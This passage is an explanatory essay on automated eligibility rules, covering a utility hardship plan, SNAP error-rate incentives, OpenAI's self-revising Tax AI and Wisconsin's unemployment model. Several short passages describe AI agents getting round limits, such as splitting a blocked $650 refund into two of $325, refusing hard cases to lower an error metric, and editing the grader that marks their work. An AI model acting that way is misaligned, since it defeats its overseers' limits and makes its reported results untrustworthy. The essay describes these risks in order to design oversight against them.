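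AWS gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent pay refunds of less than $500. In LOG_ONLY mode, a refund of $650 would still go through, but the log would show that the rule would have blocked it. After a few weeks, a manager can review these refunds and decide whether the limit makes sense before switching to ENFORCE. Any existing limits have to stay in place during the trial, because the new rule doesn't block refunds in LOG_ONLY mode.

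For the hardship plan, the trial would compare the rules' decisions with the clerks'. If the utility receives 10,000 applications a month and one in 200 comes from a disabled household with a high debt and exactly one default, a month's log would contain about 50 such households that the rules refused. If the clerks applied the policy correctly, every such household that met the income limit would appear as a disagreement. As with a replay of old cases, the trial would miss the error if the clerks had always made it too. The trial would also show that rule 5 delays a third of approved households, which a manager who approved one harmless-looking line might not have expected.

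A trial can't show how people will react to the rules, because no household receives a refusal it could appeal. An AI agent may also behave differently once a rule starts to block it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another way when someone denies them permission, so an agent that can't pay a refund of $650 might try two of $325. The utility should watch the first weeks after release closely, and may want to start with a small share of applications.

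### An error rate that leaves out wrongful refusals

Once rules are in use, managers usually follow a few numbers, and a badly chosen number can make harmful rules look good. For example, the best-known measure of SNAP, the US food aid program, is the payment error rate, the share of benefits that states pay in the wrong amount. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that this rate covers only households that received benefits. It therefore doesn't count households that a state wrongly refused.

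A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals, terminations and suspensions. It was 44.5% in fiscal year 2023, but this includes procedural faults such as late or unclear letters. The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, which is still a serious problem. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) greatly overstates the problem by treating the whole 44.5% as wrongful refusals and cut-offs.

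FRAC is right about the incentive, because a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero. The federal government paid bonuses to states that performed well, including on access, until Congress ended them in 2018. Under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026). The first payments are due in fiscal 2028, but the states with the highest error rates get at least a year's delay, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*.

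Suppose a caseworker has an application with confusing proof of income. If the state approves it and gets the amount wrong, the error can count towards the penalty, but a wrongful refusal doesn't. States with a poor record on refusals must still write a plan to improve, a much weaker threat than a bill for part of the benefits. This incentive doesn't prove that states are refusing people to save money. FRAC blames wrongful refusals for a steep fall in the number of recipients, but its figures don't separate them from other causes.

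States are now buying AI tools to lower their payment error rates. Michigan's tool checks cases for possible errors before approval. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, but that the state hasn't disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Michigan says its staff make every eligibility decision. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, Michigan's case and procedural error rate was already 49.83% in fiscal 2024. A tool that checks only cases heading for approval would do little to lower that rate.

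The utility would make the same mistake if it checked only households on the hardship plan. Rule 2 never approves anyone who doesn't qualify, so a sample of its approvals would show no errors, however many disabled households it turned away. Staff need to sample refusals too, though they would still miss people who gave up. FRAC notes that when SNAP applicants can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can refuse them for not completing it and record the refusal as proper.

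A misleading number is more dangerous when an AI agent revises the rules to improve it. An agent whose only goal is a lower payment error rate could succeed by refusing every difficult case.

### OpenAI's tax agents

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes Tax AI, a system that revises itself using its users' corrections. OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built it for a network of more than 30 American accounting firms. It reads clients' documents and drafts their tax returns, and an accountant corrects and approves each one. It processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season.

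Tax AI records what it proposed, which document each value came from, what the accountant changed and what the firm filed. Software groups similar corrections. If accountants keep filling in the number of days a property was rented, for example, the repeated correction becomes a task for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can change which documents the system reads, which fields it extracts and how it enters them in the tax software. Codex then runs a test for the missing field and a wider set of tests to check that nothing else has broken. It proposes the change to engineers, who decide whether to release it.

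At launch, a quarter of Tax AI's draft returns had at least 75% of their fields right. Six weeks later, 86% did, even though the system had moved on to more complicated returns. Accuracy is measured by comparing the drafts with the filed returns, so a wrong value that an accountant overlooks and files counts as correct. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. If accountants do the same at the height of the tax season, the measured accuracy will rise, and the system will have fewer corrections to learn from.

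Codex can also change the grader, the program that marks its work, if the grader counts harmless differences as failures. This is sometimes necessary, but it also lets the agent hide a failure without fixing it. The original documents and filed returns are read-only, which protects the evidence. The engineers, ideally with an accountant, should review any change to the grader separately from the work being graded.

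### When a correction changes the policy

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an accountant's correction may reflect professional judgment, a preference or a change made elsewhere in the process, rather than a fault. People review the repeated differences before Codex gets a task, and unclear cases go back to the product team.

This sorting is the most important control in the whole arrangement, because a correction and a change of policy can look identical in the data. Suppose clerks at the utility often override the rules in three situations:

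- They approve disabled households with one earlier default. The policy requires this, so changing rule 2 corrects an error.
- They approve households that owe $520, because refusing them over $20 seems harsh. The policy sets the limit at $500, so raising it in the rules would change the policy.
- They ignore debts to other companies. The policy doesn't define "debt", so turning this habit into a rule would settle an open question.

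An agent that learned from overrides would see three repeated patterns and might write all three into the rules. Only the first change follows from the policy as written. The other two may be sensible, but the managers responsible for the policy have to make them, and should change its text at the same time. If the provenance record for a new rule cannot quote a passage in the current policy that supports it, the revision needs more than an engineer's approval.

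*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a similar practice in a system that turns an organization's policies into rules for reviewing contracts. Before changing anything, a legal expert decides whether the problem lies in the facts the model extracted, in how the rule combines them or in the circumstances of one contract. The expert then makes the narrowest correction that fixes it. In one example, the lawyers decided that a flagged clause needed no action in that contract, so they recorded an exception for it and left the rule unchanged. A system that learned automatically from their decision might have stopped flagging the clause in every contract.

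A solver can list the kinds of households a revision would affect before anyone approves it. Some changes also need approval from outside the organization. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation as Due Process* that states have had to get federal approval to use AI in SNAP because it counts as a "major change" under the regulations.

### The system that "taught itself" the rules

Ho and colleagues also quote a Wisconsin official who said of the state's unemployment system that "AI taught itself all of the eligibility rules in the state" and had made no mistakes. Wisconsin had a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims during the pandemic. It worked with Google to train a model on four million claims that people had already decided. The model then estimated the probability that the state should approve a new claim.

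The model learned to predict what staff would decide, so if clerks had often misread a provision, it could learn the misreading. It also couldn't learn a provision that takes effect next month, because past claims contain nothing about it. The model produced no written rules to compare with the statute, so an auditor couldn't list its criteria, let alone fill in a source passage for each.

The model had a narrower role than the quotation suggests, because it dealt only with holds, where the state couldn't immediately confirm that a claimant was eligible. It could release a hold, so the person got paid, or leave it for staff. Officials stressed that the state denied no benefits because of the model, and that it cleared the backlog in a month. Restricting the model to those two choices was a sensible way to limit the harm to claimants who needed money quickly, although someone paid by mistake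 may later have to return the money.

State auditors contradicted the claim of no mistakes, projecting error rates between 5.5% and 26.8%, depending on the week. Ho and colleagues caution that it is unclear how these rates compare with those of human staff. The state had tested the model before use but had no adequate procedure for checking its accuracy afterwards. In a summary carried by WisPolitics, the auditors called the use of the model a significant deficiency in internal control. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau recommended that the state monitor the model's accuracy and keep records of the results. The agency using the model rejected ongoing tests, apparently because it thought the model needed attention only when the law or policy changed.

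### Repaying people after a correction

Correcting a rule helps future applicants, but the people it has already harmed may not know that anything went wrong. In Michigan, an automated system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. Blake reports that the state later reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud.

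After fixing rule 2, the utility should rerun every application since April 1, when the rule took effect, and find the households whose result changes. It should offer them the plan without making them apply again, and refund any late fees or reconnection charges they would have avoided on the plan. If a correction shows that the rules approved some households by mistake, managers have to decide whether those households can stay on the plan, and the agent shouldn't remove them automatically.

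Some people affected by the rule will be missing from the files. A disabled customer who heard that a neighbour had been refused after one default may never have applied, so the utility should also announce the correction on its bills.
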